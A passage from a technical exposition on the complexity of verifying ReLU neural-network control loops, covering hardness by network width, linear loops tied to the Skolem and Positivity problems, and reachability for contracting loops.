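| 3 | NP-complete | Open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the problem is already NP-hard at width 2. At width 3, one neuron carries the code of a truth assignment, one carries a record of failed clauses, and one is free for calculations. The fourth neuron measures how far the input is from a valid code.

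This number comes from the small map in the section on binary horizons. In its ideal form, the map returns 1 if the first base-4 digit of x is 0 or 2, and otherwise removes that digit, so it is zero only at ¼ and ¾. Applying it twice gives zeros at 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16, and each further application doubles the number of zeros. The network replaces the ideal map's jumps at ¼ and ¾ with steep lines, and this continuous version needs only width 2. It creates some false zeros, but they all lie close enough to valid shorter codes for a later filter to handle them.

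Bournez and colleagues conclude that the complexity of verifying loops of width 4 depends on depth and the number of steps, not on width. They see restricting the dynamics or the weights as the remaining way to make verification efficient.

### Loops without any ReLUs

The most drastic restriction is to remove the nonlinearity. If the controller and the plant are both linear, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. When the horizon is written in unary, solving one linear program per step decides reachability, even from a region of starting states.

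When the number of steps is unbounded, the difficulty of verification depends on the target. Ravindran Kannan and Richard Lipton showed in the 1980s that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a linear loop starting at a given point ever reaches another given point. A single target point fixes every coordinate, which leaves few possible values for the number of steps. For example, if each step doubles the state, reaching 96 from 3 takes exactly five steps, and 100 is unreachable from 3.

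A hyperplane fixes only one combination of the coordinates, and this makes the problem much harder. Consider the loop

(x, y, z) → (y, z, 4x − 4y + 2z), starting at (−3, −2, 8).

The value of x first reaches exactly 0 at step 38. Its values begin −3, −2, 8, 12, −16, −48, 16, 160 and change sign irregularly, and at step 37 x is −3,456,106,496. The formula for x is the sum of an oscillating part and a slowly growing part. By step 38 the oscillation has an amplitude of about six billion and the other part is only about 700, but the two happen to cancel.

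The general question is the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches 0. Algorithms exist for recurrences that use up to four earlier terms, which correspond to loops with up to four variables, but nobody knows whether one exists for five or more. The related Positivity problem asks whether all terms stay at or above 0, and corresponds to reachability when the target is a half-space. Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell solved it for up to five variables in 2014. They also showed that an algorithm for six would settle open questions about how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

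Even for loops with no ReLUs and one starting state, no known algorithm decides in every case whether the loop ever enters an unsafe half-space. The problem might still be decidable, unlike the corresponding problem for ReLU loops.

### Contracting loops

A loop is contracting if each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor λ < 1. All runs then approach the same fixed point, which limits how long a verifier has to search.

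The vehicle with its original controller is a simple example, although only its speed contracts. Above 10 m/s, each step halves the difference between the speed and 10. A vehicle that starts at 28 m/s or less is therefore moving at no more than 11.125 m/s after four steps. It cannot reach the unsafe speed of 12 m/s after that, so checking steps 0 to 3 is enough to decide whether it is safe for all time.

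In general, let D be the largest distance between a starting state and the fixed point, and δ the distance from the fixed point to the target. Once the number of steps exceeds log(D/δ)/log(1/λ), no run can reach the target. For a ReLU loop with a linear plant, the fixed point solves a system of linear equations, so it has polynomially many digits, and δ is either 0 or at least 2⁻ᑫ for some polynomial q. With a fixed λ, a polynomial number of steps is therefore enough. Reachability without a horizon is then in NP, provided that the fixed point is not on the target's boundary. (If the fixed point is inside the target, every run eventually enters it.)

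If the fixed point is on the boundary, contraction does not make verification easier. Dividing the new state by 20 after each step turns the linear loop above into a contracting one with λ = ½. Its first coordinate still first reaches 0 at step 38, because dividing by 20 never turns a nonzero number into zero. The Skolem problem is therefore just as hard for contracting loops.

The same trick works for the controller that executes a two-counter program. Froese and colleagues remove biases from a network by multiplying them by an extra input. Here, that input can be an extra state variable w that starts at 1. Scaling the state then scales the controller's output by the same factor, so dividing by a large enough constant at every step makes the loop contract without changing the ratios between its variables. The program stops exactly when pc/w equals the number of the STOP line. Reachability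 is therefore undecidable for contracting ReLU loops if the target's boundary may contain the fixed point. These arguments about contracting loops have not been peer-reviewed.

Allowing a tolerance makes contraction more useful. Suppose two state variables range from 0 to 1, each step at least halves the larger of the two coordinate differences between any two runs (λ = ½), and the tolerance is 0.02. A 50 × 50 grid of starting points has a point within 0.01 of every possible start, and runs from those two points stay within 0.01 of each other. After seven steps, every run is within 0.01 of the fixed point. If none of the 2,500 simulated runs comes within 0.02 of the target in seven steps, no run ever reaches it. Four state variables would require 6.25 million simulations. For a fixed number of variables, the running time is polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is now the tolerance, but halving δ multiplies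 the number of starting points by 2 to the power of the number of variables.

An engineer also has to prove that the loop contracts. Froese and colleagues show that computing the largest factor by which a ReLU network can stretch distances is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Contraction is easier to prove for lattice controllers because their first layer lists their affine functions. For a controller with one output, it is enough to combine each of the N functions with the plant and check that no resulting matrix stretches distances by more than λ.

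If λ is very close to 1, the search can still be long. With λ = 1 − 2⁻²⁰ and D/δ = 100, it takes almost five million steps. When the input gives λ in binary, the number of steps can be exponential, and the argument above shows only that reachability is in NEXP. The NEXP-hardness proof for binary horizons does not directly apply, because it shifts the tape by multiplying numbers by 4, which a contracting loop cannot do. Contraction plausibly makes this case easier than NEXP, but this is only a conjecture.
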